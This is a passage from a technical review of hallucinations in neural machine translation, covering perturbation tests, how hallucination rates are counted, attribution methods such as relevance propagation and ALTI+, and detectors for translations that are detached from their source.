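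A model may also copy the source instead of translating it. Xu and colleagues therefore exclude any output whose BLEU score against the altered source is 0.5 or higher. Raunak and colleagues' pseudocode for their test has no such step, although they exclude copying from their categories of natural hallucination.

The model may also translate the sentence correctly but into the wrong language. Guerreiro and colleagues found this among the outputs of the 2023 version of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Some of ChatGPT's other flagged outputs were not translations. One was useless to someone who needs a translation, but no reader would mistake it for one. Given a sentence about the history of Luxembourg with a stray "it" at the beginning, ChatGPT replied in Vietnamese that this was an English sentence and could not be translated into Vietnamese.

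In another example, the source was a sentence about fish dying from a toxin in the water, with a stray "be" at the beginning. ChatGPT translated it into Bengali, and a second system translated the output back into English as saying that fish are at risk of problems due to high levels of salt. This is a serious mistranslation, but it is still about fish and something harmful in the water. When asked to translate into Croatian a sentence about the use of Italian and Latin, ChatGPT wrote about mysterious figures hiding behind the Spartacist Alliance. The test counts both as hallucinations, although only the Croatian output is detached from its source.

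Guerreiro and colleagues thought no earlier study had properly validated the test, so they hired annotators for ten languages to check 223 of the translations it had flagged, more than half of the total. The annotators found that 194 (87%) contained text detached from the source. Another 19 (9%) had other errors, such as mistranslations or missing content, and 10 (4%) were correct.

So the test is fairly precise, at least with these thresholds and well-translated sentences. But the annotators only had to find some detached text in a translation, so fewer than 87% could have been detached as a whole. An automatic check in the preprint gave a similar result. The methods the group used for natural hallucinations, which detect a low source share or repeated phrases, would also have caught more than 85% of the flagged translations. The rest were mostly severe mistranslations, including copies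 and text in the wrong language.

These checks cover only flagged translations, so they don't measure how many hallucinations the test misses. The test could easily miss a perturbed translation that gets the first few words right and then changes the subject, because those words are enough to keep the overlap above the threshold. The precision could also be lower in other studies. For example, Agarwal and colleagues accepted any sentence with an adjusted BLEU above 0.09, which includes many sentences that a model could reasonably translate in several ways.

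### Counting sentences or counting translations

Two studies with identical thresholds can still report very different hallucination rates if they count different things. Suppose a researcher inserts 300 different tokens into each sentence, one at a time, producing 300 perturbed translations per sentence. The researcher can report the share of translations that are hallucinations, or the share of sentences with at least one hallucination among their 300 translations. The second figure is never lower than the first and is usually much higher.

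If each insertion causes a hallucination with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ insertions does so is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.3%. If the researcher tries one insertion per sentence, 0.3% of sentences fail. The failure rate rises to about 9% with 30 insertions per sentence, 59% with 300, and 97% with 1,200. The model is the same in every case, and the rate rises only because the researcher tried more insertions.

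The 2018 rates of 73% and 48% are shares of sentences. They may understate the rates among acceptably translated sentences, if the group kept the discarded ones in the total. The small Transformer's 15% is almost certainly a share of sentences too, although *Hallucination* reports only that the model can be made to hallucinate "on average $15\%$ of the time". If 15% of insertions caused hallucinations, nearly every sentence would fail after a few dozen independent attempts, which would not fit the group's conclusion that the Transformer hallucinated significantly less than the recurrent model.

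If the group tried all roughly 1,200 combinations of token and position on each sentence, and the insertions were independent, a rate of 73% would mean that a single insertion caused a hallucination only about 0.11% of the time. A user who typed one extra word by accident would then have roughly a one in 900 chance of getting a hallucination, assuming the word was like those in the test.

In practice, hallucinations from different insertions are far from independent, because some sentences are much more fragile than others. Raunak and colleagues inserted 30 tokens, one at a time, into each of 100 training sentences that their model had memorised. Of the 3,000 perturbed translations, 431 (14%) were hallucinations. If these had been independent, about 99 of the 100 sentences would have produced at least one. Only 51 did, and they produced more than eight each on average.

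Clustering of this kind means that the share of translations that fail can't be calculated from the share of sentences that fail at least once. With 1,200 insertions per sentence, a sentence rate of 73% could mean that anywhere from 0.06% of translations fail, if each fragile sentence fails only once, to 73%, if each fails every time. The 0.11% figure is therefore only a guide, and the true value for the 2018 model was probably higher.

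Guerreiro and colleagues seem to have counted translations. In their preprint, one small model hallucinated for only one of five high-resource languages, and its average rate over the five was 0.017%. Its rate for that one language must have been about 0.085%, or one in 1,200. The test set has roughly 2,000 sentences, so the best fifth is about 400, and altering each in three ways gives about 1,200 perturbed translations. The 0.017% therefore appears to represent a single hallucination. The preprint also reports the number of languages for which each model hallucinated at least once. This number tends to rise with the number of attempts, as does the share of sentences in the 2018 study.

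Xu and colleagues wanted examples to analyse, not a measured rate. They started with 50,000 sentences and collected 2,200 hallucinations across three kinds of alteration. The ratio of these numbers, 4.4%, is not a hallucination rate for either sentences or translations, because one sentence could produce hallucinations under more than one alteration, and the 50,000 include sentences that the quality threshold later removed.

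## Which small changes to a sentence cause hallucinations

The 2,200 hallucinations that Xu and colleagues collected from their English–Chinese Transformer came from three kinds of change. Inserting a token at the beginning of the sentence produced 1,307, misspelling words produced 623, and title-casing, which capitalises the first letter of a word, produced 270. These counts are a poor basis for ranking how dangerous the changes are.

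All three counts started from the same 50,000 training sentences. The ranking depends on how many altered versions of each sentence were tested, but neither the paper nor its first author's dissertation, *Stronger Inductive Biases for Sample-Efficient and Controllable Neural Machine Translation* (Xu, 2023), gives that number. The inserted tokens came from the same four groups as in the 2018 experiment. If the researchers misspelled each sentence once but tried one token from each group, they tested four times as many insertions as misspellings. Insertion would then have caused an average of about 327 hallucinations per token group, roughly half as many as misspelling. If they inserted only one token per sentence, insertion caused twice as many hallucinations as misspelling for the same number of attempts.

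The changes also differed in size. An insertion always adds one token, while title-casing picked each word with a probability of 10%. In a sentence of 25 words, that picks two or three words on average and none about 7% of the time. Picked words that already have a capital don't change. So the yields show that each kind of change can make a capable Transformer hallucinate, but not which kind is most likely to do so. Guerreiro and colleagues later used the same three kinds, with frequent tokens for the insertions, but their main results combine all three.

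What each change does to the token sequence is easier to compare, and it differs a good deal from one kind to the next.

### Inserted tokens

Inserting one token into a 30-token source sentence keeps all the original tokens in the same order. If the translation then fails, the extra token must have disrupted how the model uses the other 30.

In the 2018 experiment, common tokens appeared to disrupt a recurrent model more than rare ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* tested a Romanian–English Transformer whose noisy training data had made it prone to hallucination. The researchers took 200 sentences that the model translated well and inserted either an unknown token or "e", a frequent Romanian word meaning "is", at the same positions. They then used BLEU to score each new translation against the original translation. The unknown token lowered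 the score much more than "e" did, to about 30 out of 100 at the worst position. An Estonian–English model's score stayed above 50 even with the unknown token.

Unknown tokens are unusual in a model that uses byte pair encoding, because the encoding can split any rare word into smaller pieces. But it can't split a character that is missing from the vocabulary, as Bérard, Calapodescu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Translation of Restaurant Reviews*. Emojis were a common example in their data. In one Romanian sentence, the unknown character was an opening quotation mark. The sentence was about a journalist who founded a Romanian-language periodical, but the model translated it as a statement that part of an EU directive is to apply.

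Nobody had altered that sentence. Human judges tended to give the worst ratings to sentences with unknown tokens, but those sentences might also have been harder to translate for other reasons. The insertion test rules out those other reasons because it keeps the rest of the sentence the same.

However, inserting common tokens can also cause hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues drew all 30 of their inserted tokens from the 100 most common in the training data, and these caused hallucinations in 51 of their 100 memorised sentences. The same tokens caused hallucinations in only one sentence in a comparison group of 100 other training sentences.

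These results are compatible. An unknown token probably does more harm to a given sentence than a common one, but either can cause a hallucination if the sentence is fragile. Rare words differ from unknown tokens because the model has seen them at least a few times and has learned vectors for them, whereas it may have had almost no training on the unknown token. The Romanian experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether the risk rises steadily from common words to rare ones. Xu and colleagues inserted tokens from the whole frequency range, which could have helped to answer this, but they published only the total. A hallucination clearly does not require a rare token, and there is only weak evidence that rarity matters among ordinary words.

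The evidence on position is a little better. In the Romanian test, inserting the token later in the sentence did less damage. Some of this difference may come from measuring damage with BLEU. If the decoder translates normally until it reaches the extra token in the source and writes nonsense from then on, an insertion four-fifths of the way through would leave about four-fifths of the translation unchanged, and BLEU would stay high. An insertion at the beginning would leave nothing unchanged. BLEU would therefore fall more for early insertions even if every position were equally likely to make the decoder fail.

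For the same reason, the usual test for hallucinations is more likely to detect early failures. This may partly explain why inserting a token at the beginning is considered the most reliable way to cause hallucinations.

### Misspellings

A misspelling adds no word, but it can change the token sequence more than an insertion does. Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) give a simple example in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*. With a vocabulary built from about 5,000 byte pair encoding steps, "language" is a single token. If a typist swaps two letters and writes "langauge", the tokenizer produces four:

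$$\text{language}\;\rightarrow\;\text{la}\cdot\text{ng}\cdot\text{au}\cdot\text{ge}$$

The arrow here marks the effect of the typing error. The misspelled word never forms the pair that would complete "language", so byte pair encoding stops at shorter pieces. Instead of the usual vector for "language", the encoder receives four vectors for fragments that also appear in many unrelated words, and it has to infer their combined meaning from context.

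Peters and Martins measured this fragmentation in a small English–French model from OPUS, an open collection of translation data and models. The model's tokenizer used 1.25 tokens per English word on clean text and 2.71 after they replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. At these rates, a 25-word sentence grows from about 31 tokens to about 68. Even deleting letters lengthens the token sequence, although it shortens the text.

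The best evidence that tokenisation causes much of the damage comes from a model without tokens on the source side. Salesky and colleagues rendered each source sentence as an image, cut the image into overlapping slices, and turned each slice into a vector. They left the rest of the Transformer unchanged. A misspelled word looks much like the correct one, so most of its slices are similar. With about 200,000 German–English training pairs, the image model had a BLEU score of 35.1 on clean text, compared with 33.6 for the ordinary model. On German text with rearranged letters, the image model scored 25.9, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary model.

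But fragmentation alone doesn't necessarily ruin a translation. For GPT-3.5, the same keyboard errors raised the number of tokens per English word from 1.24 to 2.23, about two-thirds of the increase for the OPUS model. Yet GPT-3.5's fitted loss of quality in English–French translation was only about a ninth of OPUS's, because it can usually still interpret the pieces of a misspelled word.

Most misspellings cause ordinary mistakes rather than hallucinations. In a French example from Salesky and colleagues, digits replaced some similar-looking letters, so "70 ans" ("70 years") became "70 an5" and "une" ("a") became "un3". The sentence was about a 70-year-old man who would like a new hip, but the ordinary model's translation was about a 75-year-old man who wants "a third new hip". Both errors come from digits in the source.

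Another of their examples looks much more like a hallucination. Written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, and adding the marks for them is correct but unusual. The marks turn the Arabic word for "book" from one token into five. Salesky and colleagues added them to every word of a sentence meaning "I'm Canadian, and I'm the youngest of seven kids." The ordinary model translated it as "We grew up as a teacher, and we gave me a hug." The image model got it nearly right, with "sisters" in place of "kids". The marks probably caused the ordinary model's hallucination, but the example doesn't include its translation of the unmarked sentence, which would be needed to confirm this.

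Some misspelled words still split into pieces that a model can use. In *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*, Anastasopoulos (2019) tested the winning English–German system from the 2018 WMT competition on real English errors, mostly made by language learners. The correct "dancing" splits into "danc" and "ing", while the misspelled "danceing" splits into "dance" and "ing", which keeps the ending and a familiar word. Errors in verb endings were among those the system recovered from most often, meaning that it produced exactly the same translation as for the corrected sentence. It recovered least often from wrongly chosen words, such as a wrong noun or conjunction, but this is hardly a fault because a different noun should change the translation.

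Several errors in a sentence did far more damage than one. The translation stayed the same for about 32% of sentences with one error, 13% with two, and 6% with three. When the translations differed, they usually still had a lot in common. Anastasopoulos found an average BLEU overlap of about 59 after one error and about 28 after more than nine. A hallucination would score close to zero, but these averages don't show whether any occurred.

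### Capital letters

"Honte" and "HONTE" are the same French word, meaning "disgrace", but a case-sensitive tokenizer treats every letter after the first as different. According to *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019), the model therefore has to learn the upper-case and lower-case forms as if they were unrelated words, and byte pair encoding splits capitalised words that were absent from its training text into too many pieces.

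Bérard and colleagues' French–English model translated "une honte !" as "A disgrace!" but "UNE HONTE !" as "A HONEY!" The tokenizer had split "HONTE" into "H", "ON" and "TE", and "HONEY" also begins with the tokens "H" and "ON". Apparently the model began to copy the French word and then completed it as an English one. Bérard and colleagues call this a hallucination, although the model seems to have followed the source too closely at first.

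In two other examples, the model handled capitals differently, and its output was not detached from the source. It copied "DE LOIN!" ("by far!") into an otherwise English sentence. When a review praised an "ESCALOPE DE VEAU MONTAGNARDE", a veal dish, and joked that the diner could no longer get up from the chair, the translation mentioned the chair but omitted the veal.

To measure the overall effect, Bérard and colleagues changed the case of every word in a test set of 1,838 sentences from restaurant reviews, and ignored case when scoring the translations. The ordinary model scored 32.4 BLEU with everything in lower case, 26.7 with a capital at the start of each word, and 16.0 with everything in capitals. Title-casing is therefore a much milder change than full capitals. Xu and colleagues used title-casing, and only on a tenth of the words, so their 270 hallucinations are little evidence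 about text written entirely in capitals, such as the German sentence about the right to choose a profession that one of their own models turned into nonsense.

An input format called "inline casing" recovered most of the lost quality. It gives the model each word in lower case, followed by a special token if the word had capitals, so "HONTE" becomes the familiar "honte" plus an upper-case marker. This raised the score for all-capitals text from 16.0 to 31.1 and hardly changed the score on the unaltered reviews. Since the markers kept the capitals in the input, almost all of the loss must have come from the unfamiliar tokens.

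### Deletions

The effect of deleting a letter depends on how the model splits text into tokens. With byte pair encoding, the misspelling may turn one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. In a character-level model, the input loses one token and the others stay the same. Deleting a whole word also leaves the other words intact, but it removes part of the meaning.

A group working on translation between Chinese and English tried deleting each character or word in a sentence, one at a time. They tested character and word models, trained on either 1 million or 10 million sentences. In one case, deleting the "m" from "maternal breastfeeding" turned the translation into a line about funds for UN peacekeeping.

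Character models also produced severe errors, so a change to the input can cause hallucination without breaking a familiar token into pieces. A single missing character is enough, even when every other token stays the same. Results from the image model and from capital letters suggest that fragmentation makes failure more likely.

Severe errors were very rare, with rates from 0.007% to 0.32% depending on the setting. These are almost certainly percentages of the altered sentences, because a single failure would be 0.007% of the original sentences only if the test set had more than 14,000 of them. With 100 deletions per original sentence, a rate of 0.32% could still mean that up to 32% of the original sentences have at least one deletion that causes a severe error.

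Milder instability is much more common. Marzieh Fadaee and Christof Monz of the University of Amsterdam removed adverbs, inserted common words, changed numbers by up to five, and swapped gendered pronouns, keeping every sentence correct and plausible. *Researchers Explore Surprising Behavior of Neural Machine Translation*, an article on the language industry news site Slator, reports that the translation changed in a major way in 18% of cases with a recurrent model and 13% with a Transformer. Most of the unexpected changes were paraphrases or dropped words, and many did no harm. Human annotators found that 19% of the changes they observed with the Transformer affected translation quality.

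This difference in frequency explains why deleting a word lowered the average translation score more than deleting a character did in the deletion experiment, even though some kinds of severe error were more likely after deleting a character. The average depends almost entirely on small losses that affect nearly every sentence. When a word is missing from the source, even a perfect translation of what remains lacks something the reference translation contains, so it loses points.

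Suppose, as an illustration, that this costs every translation 3 BLEU points. Suppose also that 0.32% of translations fail completely and lose 40 points each. The complete failures then lower the average by

$$0.0032\times 40\approx 0.13\text{ points}$$

Doubling the number of complete failures would lower the average score by another 0.13 points, far less than the 3 points lost to the missing words. If deleting a character lowered a typical translation's score by only 1 point but caused twice as many complete failures, the average would still be much higher than with the missing words. Researchers therefore have to count the complete failures directly to find out which changes cause hallucinations.

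## What happens inside the model, and whether it also happens on ordinary text

To study what goes wrong inside the model when it hallucinates, Xu and colleagues used their 2,200 matched pairs, each made up of a good translation and the hallucination that the same model produced after a small change to the source sentence. For every token in both outputs, they estimated how much each source token had contributed to the model's prediction, then compared the two patterns of contributions.

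### Dividing a prediction among the input tokens

Their main tool was layerwise relevance propagation, a method from image recognition that Voita and colleagues had adapted to the Transformer. It starts with the score that the model gave to its most probable next token and passes that score back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input tokens. The part of the score that a neuron holds is its relevance. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, then neuron $i$ in the layer below receives

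$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=v_{ij}R_j,\qquad \sum_i v_{ij}=1$$

Because the fractions $v_{ij}$ sum to one, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This conservation principle lets researchers interpret the results as shares of a whole.

The fractions depend on how strongly each lower neuron pushed the upper one towards a higher value. Let $z_{ij}$ be the value of neuron $i$ multiplied by the weight that connects it to neuron $j$. Both groups used a version of the method that counts only positive contributions. Leaving out a small correction for constant terms, it is

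$$v_{ij}=\frac{\max(z_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(z_{kj},0)}$$

Suppose a neuron with relevance 0.6 received contributions of +3, +1 and −2 from three neurons below it. It passes three quarters of its relevance (0.45) to the first, one quarter (0.15) to the second, and nothing to the third. Attention layers don't have this simple form, so Voita and colleagues replaced them with a linear approximation. They also tried counting negative contributions, but the resulting patterns did not look reasonable.

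In a translation model, the relevance enters at the top of the decoder. At each decoder layer, some of it crosses to the encoder and travels down to the source tokens. The rest ends up on the prefix. With the total set to 1, the contributions at step $t$ satisfy

$$\sum_i R_t(x_i)+\sum_{j<t}R_t(y_j)=1$$

where $R_t(x_i)$ is the contribution of source token $i$ and $R_t(y_j)$ that of prefix token $j$. A source share of 0.7 therefore means a prefix share of 0.3. At the first step there is no prefix yet, so the source share is always 1.

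### Why attention weights are a poorer guide

Attention weights require no extra computation, since the model already produces them, and Agarwal and colleagues relied on them in 2018. However, they don't provide the same information, because a weight measures only how much of a vector goes into the average, and vectors differ in length. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5.

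This matters most for the end token, the marker that closes the source sentence. It often gets very high attention weights, which several researchers took as a sign of hallucination. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, by Ferrando and colleagues, cites earlier findings that the vectors attention takes from the end token and the final punctuation mark have almost zero length. It also reports that when the end token gets more attention, more of the layer's output comes from the decoder's own state, which bypasses the attention step through a direct connection. High attention to the end token thus lets the decoder skip the source for one step. This is often appropriate, for example when the next token completes a word already begun in the prefix.

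The encoder creates another problem by mixing information between positions. In the German–English model that Ferrando and colleagues trained, only 41% of the final encoder vector at a given position came from the token at that position, so attention to the fifth vector is only partly attention to the fifth token. The choice of layer also matters. The match between source and target words tends to be clearest in the decoder's second-to-last layer, but *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) follows earlier work in averaging the weights over all attention heads of the last layer.

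Ferrando and colleagues' own method, ALTI+, avoids these problems in a different way from relevance propagation. The output of an attention block is a sum of vectors, one from each input, and ALTI+ measures how close each of these vectors is to the sum. If $\tilde{x}$ is the sum and $T_j$ the vector from input $j$, the contribution of input $j$ is

$$c_j=\frac{\max(0,\ \|\tilde{x}\|-\|\tilde{x}-T_j\|)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|\tilde{x}\|-\|\tilde{x}-T_k\|)}$$

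where $\|\cdot\|$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the sum is (3, 1) and its two parts are (2, 1) and (1, 0). The sum has size 4, and the parts lie at distances 1 and 3 from it, so their contributions are 3/4 and 1/4. ALTI+ does this for every layer and multiplies the resulting tables together, which traces all the paths from an input token to the decoder's final vector. It stops just before the step that turns this vector into word probabilities, so it can't explain why the model preferred one word to another.

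Ferrando and colleagues checked the contributions from a single decoder layer against 508 sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. The error rate was 47.7% for raw attention weights and 38.8% for the contributions. Both rates are fairly high, but perfect agreement isn't the goal, because a model needn't use the source the way a human would align it.

### Three hypotheses about the source

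Xu and colleagues tested three ideas about what a hallucinating model does with its source sentence:

- It uses the source too little and relies on its own prefix instead. This is the idea that Voita and colleagues tested.
- It relies on only a few source tokens. Agarwal and colleagues suggested this after looking at the attention weights of their recurrent models.
- It relies on the same source tokens at every step. Several groups had noticed such a pattern in attention weights, usually with the weight fixed on the full stop or the end token. Xu and colleagues turned the observation into a general hypothesis that doesn't specify which tokens are involved.

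The first hypothesis failed on the matched pairs, because the source share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1. The end token supplied a similar part of the source contribution in both groups, 10.8% in the hallucinations and 11.2% in the good translations. The hypothesis would have been partly right if the extra share had come from this token, which carries little of the sentence's meaning. Both figures are well above the 3% or so that each token would get from an even split in a 30-token sentence. Voita and colleagues had also found that the end token contributed unusually heavily in ordinary English–French translation. They suggest that the model uses the last few tokens to track how far it is from the end of the sentence.

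Voita et al. and Ferrando et al. did find a low source share, but they had altered the prefix, not the source. A fluent but unrelated prefix gives strong hints about the next word that conflict with the source. In Xu et al.'s pairs, the model generated its first token from the altered source alone, so the problem had to start with how it processed the source.

The failures in the two kinds of experiment also seem to differ in how source contributions are distributed. With an unrelated prefix, the contributions were spread widely over the sentence and stayed that way at every position, whereas in Xu and colleagues' hallucinations they were concentrated on a few tokens. The prefix experiments are therefore better evidence about how a model continues after a bad opening than about why a misspelled source leads it to produce one.

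Voita and colleagues also trained a model with 10% of the source tokens replaced by random ones. When this model continued an unrelated prefix, its source share was lower than the ordinary model's. Replacing target tokens instead had the opposite effect. Training on damaged source sentences, which is roughly how Agarwal and colleagues made their model more robust to inserted tokens, may therefore also make a model rely less on the source.

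### A few tokens, and always the same ones

To test the second idea, Xu and colleagues averaged each source token's contribution over all output steps, scaled so that the average token scores 1, and counted the share of tokens above a threshold. This share was lower in the hallucinations, as predicted. The tokens above the threshold in hallucinations were mostly at the beginning of the source, while the good translations drew more on the end.

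The shift towards the beginning also occurred when the change was a misspelling or a capital letter at a random place. At least in those cases, the model can't simply have been attending to the altered token.

For the third idea, they defined a score called source contribution staticity. It splits the output into segments of $k$ tokens, averages the contribution vectors within each segment, and measures how similar neighbouring segments are:

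$$s_k=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\cos(\bar{R}_m,\bar{R}_{m+1})$$

Here $M$ is the number of segments, and $\bar{R}_m$ lists the average contribution of each source token to segment $m$. The cosine is 1 if two lists have the same proportions and 0 if no source token contributes to both segments.

Take a source of three tokens and segments of one token. If the contributions are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) at every step, each cosine is 1, and so is the staticity. If the model moves on to the second source token, the next list is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and the cosine is

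$$\frac{0.8\times0.1+0.1\times0.8+0.1\times0.1}{0.8^2+0.1^2+0.1^2}=\frac{0.17}{0.66}\approx 0.26$$

A good translation should have a low score because the decoder moves through the source as it translates. Longer segments make it possible to detect loops. If the model alternates between these two lists, every cosine is 0.26 with one-token segments. With two-token segments, every segment averages (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), so the score is 1. Xu and colleagues calculated the score for segments of one, two and three tokens and used the highest.

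The table gives the difference between the hallucinations and the good translations, in standard deviations. A positive number means the hallucinations scored higher. Xu and colleagues counted an output as repetitive if it contained at least three more repeated word sequences than its source.

| Measure | Calculated from | Repetitive hallucinations | Fluent hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source tokens with a high contribution | attention weights | −1.03 | +0.51 |
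| Share of source tokens with a high contribution | relevance propagation | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| Staticity | attention weights | +1.92 | −1.10 |
| Staticity | relevance propagation | +3.16 | +2.16 |

Attention weights give opposite results for the two kinds of hallucination, which is a practical reason not to rely on them. Relevance propagation supports both hypotheses for both kinds, with much larger differences in staticity than in the share of high-contribution tokens. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen fluent hallucination has a higher staticity than a randomly chosen good translation about 94% of the time. The corresponding figure for the share of high-contribution tokens is about 79%, even though Xu and colleagues picked the threshold that gave this measure its largest difference.

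The fluent outputs are the more informative test. A model that keeps repeating a phrase will probably draw on the same source tokens each time, whatever caused the repetition. Fluent text doesn't repeat in this way, so its high staticity needs another explanation.

The two successful hypotheses also overlap. In the toy example, a translation that focuses on each of the three tokens in turn, from first to last, has the same average contribution from all of them. The average becomes uneven only if the focus stays in the same place. Focus alone is a good sign, since Voita and colleagues found that models trained on more data had more focused source contributions at each step. Hallucinations differ mainly in that the focus doesn't move.

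### What a fixed pattern implies

A fixed pattern explains how the source can have a large share in a translation that has nothing to do with it. Let $c_t$ stand for what the decoder takes from the source at step $t$. If this is nearly the same $c$ at every step, then

$$p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)\approx p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},c)$$

The constant $c$ can influence every prediction, for example by making formal language or a certain subject more likely. But it can't indicate which part of the sentence comes next, so only the prefix changes the prediction from one word to the next.

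Staticity doesn't prove this interpretation. The score records which tokens the decoder draws on, and the decoder could in principle take different information from the same token at different steps.

The matched pairs also suggest that the link between source and translation is brittle. In the Republicans Abroad example, the contributions moved around the source as the model wrote the good translation. With five letters missing, they stayed roughly the same at almost every step, even though most of the words were intact. If the model's use of the source had weakened in proportion to the damage, we would expect a translation with a few wrong words.

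Xu and colleagues compared the hallucinations with translations of the unaltered sentences, but not with good translations of altered sentences. This leaves a gap because a misspelling might make the contributions somewhat more static even when the model translates the sentence well. They also analysed only the first 15 tokens of each output, so the comparison provides little evidence about the ends of long translations.

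The pattern also does not show which part of the model fails first. The encoder may produce poor vectors for the altered words, leaving attention without useful information, or attention itself may fail. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* connects hallucinations with both problems, and especially with poor token vectors at the start of the encoder. It also finds that the decoder's attention to the source makes up for some of the errors that the encoder layers introduce.

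### The objection to artificial cases

Altered sentences are convenient for research because they produce many hallucinations, each with a good translation for comparison. But users mostly translate ordinary text, where hallucinations are rare and may have other causes. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, criticise earlier research for relying on settings that amplify hallucinations, including altered sentences, noisy training data and unfamiliar subjects. They also point out that researchers had not checked whether detection methods from those settings work outside them.

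Researchers trained a German–English Transformer on two thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate sentences from the remaining third. After removing badly matched pairs, they had about 1.3 million translations. They used various automatic methods to pick out suspicious translations, and professional translators read 3,415 of these. The translators judged 2,048 to be correct, 1,073 to contain ordinary errors, and 294 to be hallucinations. That is at least one hallucination in about every 4,400 translations. The true rate must be higher, because the translators read only a sample of the suspicious cases.

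In one hallucination, the model translated a complaint that bus and subway tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm, as a statement that the hotel is in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station. One might expect this from a decoder that uses a single source token and fills in the rest from patterns learned in training, but no source contributions are reported for this example.

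Some older detection methods did badly on this ordinary text. One rule, which researchers had used for text on unfamiliar subjects, flags any translation whose character overlap with the reference is below 1%. It flagged only 2 of the 1.3 million translations, probably in part because even unrelated English sentences usually share more letter sequences than that. Heavy attention to the end token was also a poor warning sign, because almost all the translations it flagged were correct. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that the end token matters about equally in good and bad outputs.

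The best detector was simply the model's own confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens it had written.

Guerreiro and colleagues also tried to repair the suspicious translations. For each one, they generated ten alternatives with dropout switched on, so that each alternative came from a slightly different version of the network, and chose the one with the best automatic quality score. In a sample of 200, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell by about two thirds. They conclude that most hallucinations come from "bad luck" during generation rather than a deep defect in the model.

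This result makes natural hallucinations look rather like artificial ones, since in both cases a small change separates the hallucination from a good translation. A small random change to the network often repairs a natural hallucination, and a small change to the source can cause an artificial one. The resemblance is weakest for translations completely unrelated to their source, which were the hardest to repair.

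### A detector trained only on altered sentences

Xu and colleagues tested the connection more directly. If natural hallucinations have the same internal pattern as artificial ones, a program trained to recognise the artificial ones should also find the natural ones. They trained a very small neural network, with fewer than 400 parameters, on about 1,000 outputs they had produced by altering sentences, about half of which were hallucinations. The network's only inputs were the contributions of the first and last few source tokens and the staticity for several segment lengths.

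They then applied it to the 408 English–Chinese translations that bilingual annotators had sorted, which were of unaltered text from TED talks. A similar German–English set, from European Union legislation, contained 189 hallucinations among 423 translations.

The detector reached an AUC of 96.5 for English–Chinese and 91.4 for German–English. AUC is the probability, in percent, that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen translation that isn't a hallucination, so guessing would score 50. The same detector built on attention weights reached only 68.6 and 70.1.

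Xu and colleagues also removed input features from the detector to see which ones mattered. Without staticity, the AUC fell to 80.0 for English–Chinese and 76.6 for German–English. Without the contributions of individual tokens, it hardly changed. So the feature that best separated the artificial pairs also contributed most to detection on natural text. Nobody had altered the test sentences, so the pattern can't be just a side effect of damaged words. This partly makes up for the missing comparison with harmless misspellings.

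Some natural hallucinations don't show this unusual use of the source. For example, the detector missed a translation that ended with "YOU WILL BE EXCLUSIVE", when the German sentence was about shipping goods in the condition in which they had been sent for exhibition. Xu and colleagues attribute such cases to long stretches of rare or unknown tokens that the model mistranslates. The detector also raised false alarms, most often for garbled translations that still followed the source phrase by phrase.

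These test sets use unaltered sentences, but they are far from typical because the subjects were unfamiliar to the models and Xu and colleagues deliberately selected many poor translations. This may explain why model confidence, the best signal in Guerreiro and colleagues' tests, was useless here, with an AUC of 49.8 for English–Chinese and 37.7 for German–English. Xu and colleagues found that confidence could be low for faithful translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made of common ones.

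For a more realistic test, they translated 10,000 English news sentences from 2021 and examined the 20 outputs that the detector ranked as most suspicious. Nine of them (45%) were hallucinations, compared with none in a random sample of 20.

The drop from the earlier results is mostly a matter of rarity. In the English–Chinese test set, the detector wrongly flagged about 14 of the 297 translations that weren't hallucinations, or 4.6%. Suppose it did the same on 10,000 news sentences of which 10 were hallucinations. It would find about 9 of the 10, but it would also flag

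$$9{,}990\times 0.046\approx 460$$

other translations, and only about 2% of its warnings would be correct. The real figure would probably be better, since news translations are easier to judge than the poor ones in the test set. But even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is this rare, unless it reports only its most confident cases. Finding nine hallucinations in the top 20 is a respectable result by that standard.

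Xu and colleagues got fewer false alarms by combining detectors. They flagged a translation only if their own detector agreed with one that uses multilingual sentence vectors to compare the meaning of the source and the translation. The share of correct warnings rose to 89%, but this figure is based on only about nine sentences.

In her dissertation, Xu looked for the same pattern in the training data. She searched for training pairs whose human translations resembled the natural German–English hallucinations, then measured the source contributions while the model predicted those translations. The model relied on fewer source tokens for these pairs than for randomly chosen ones, and staticity was 1.16 to 1.38 standard deviations higher. It had apparently learned to produce some translations without using much of the source, even when nothing was wrong with the source sentence and the translation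 was correct. Some of this may be harmless, because a stock phrase is easy to continue from its first few words.

### Does the source share fall after all?

Work on natural hallucinations has also revived the hypothesis that Xu and colleagues rejected. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) used ALTI+ to measure the total source share in the translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had collected. A low share identified translations completely unrelated to their source with an AUC of 98.7, compared with 93.5 for model confidence. For all hallucinations together, the AUC was 84.9, only slightly above the 83.0 for confidence.

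The figure is lower partly because Dale and colleagues averaged the source share over the whole output, so a translation that is half right can have a fairly normal score. By this measure, partly detached translations fell into two groups, one resembling complete hallucinations and the other resembling ordinary errors.

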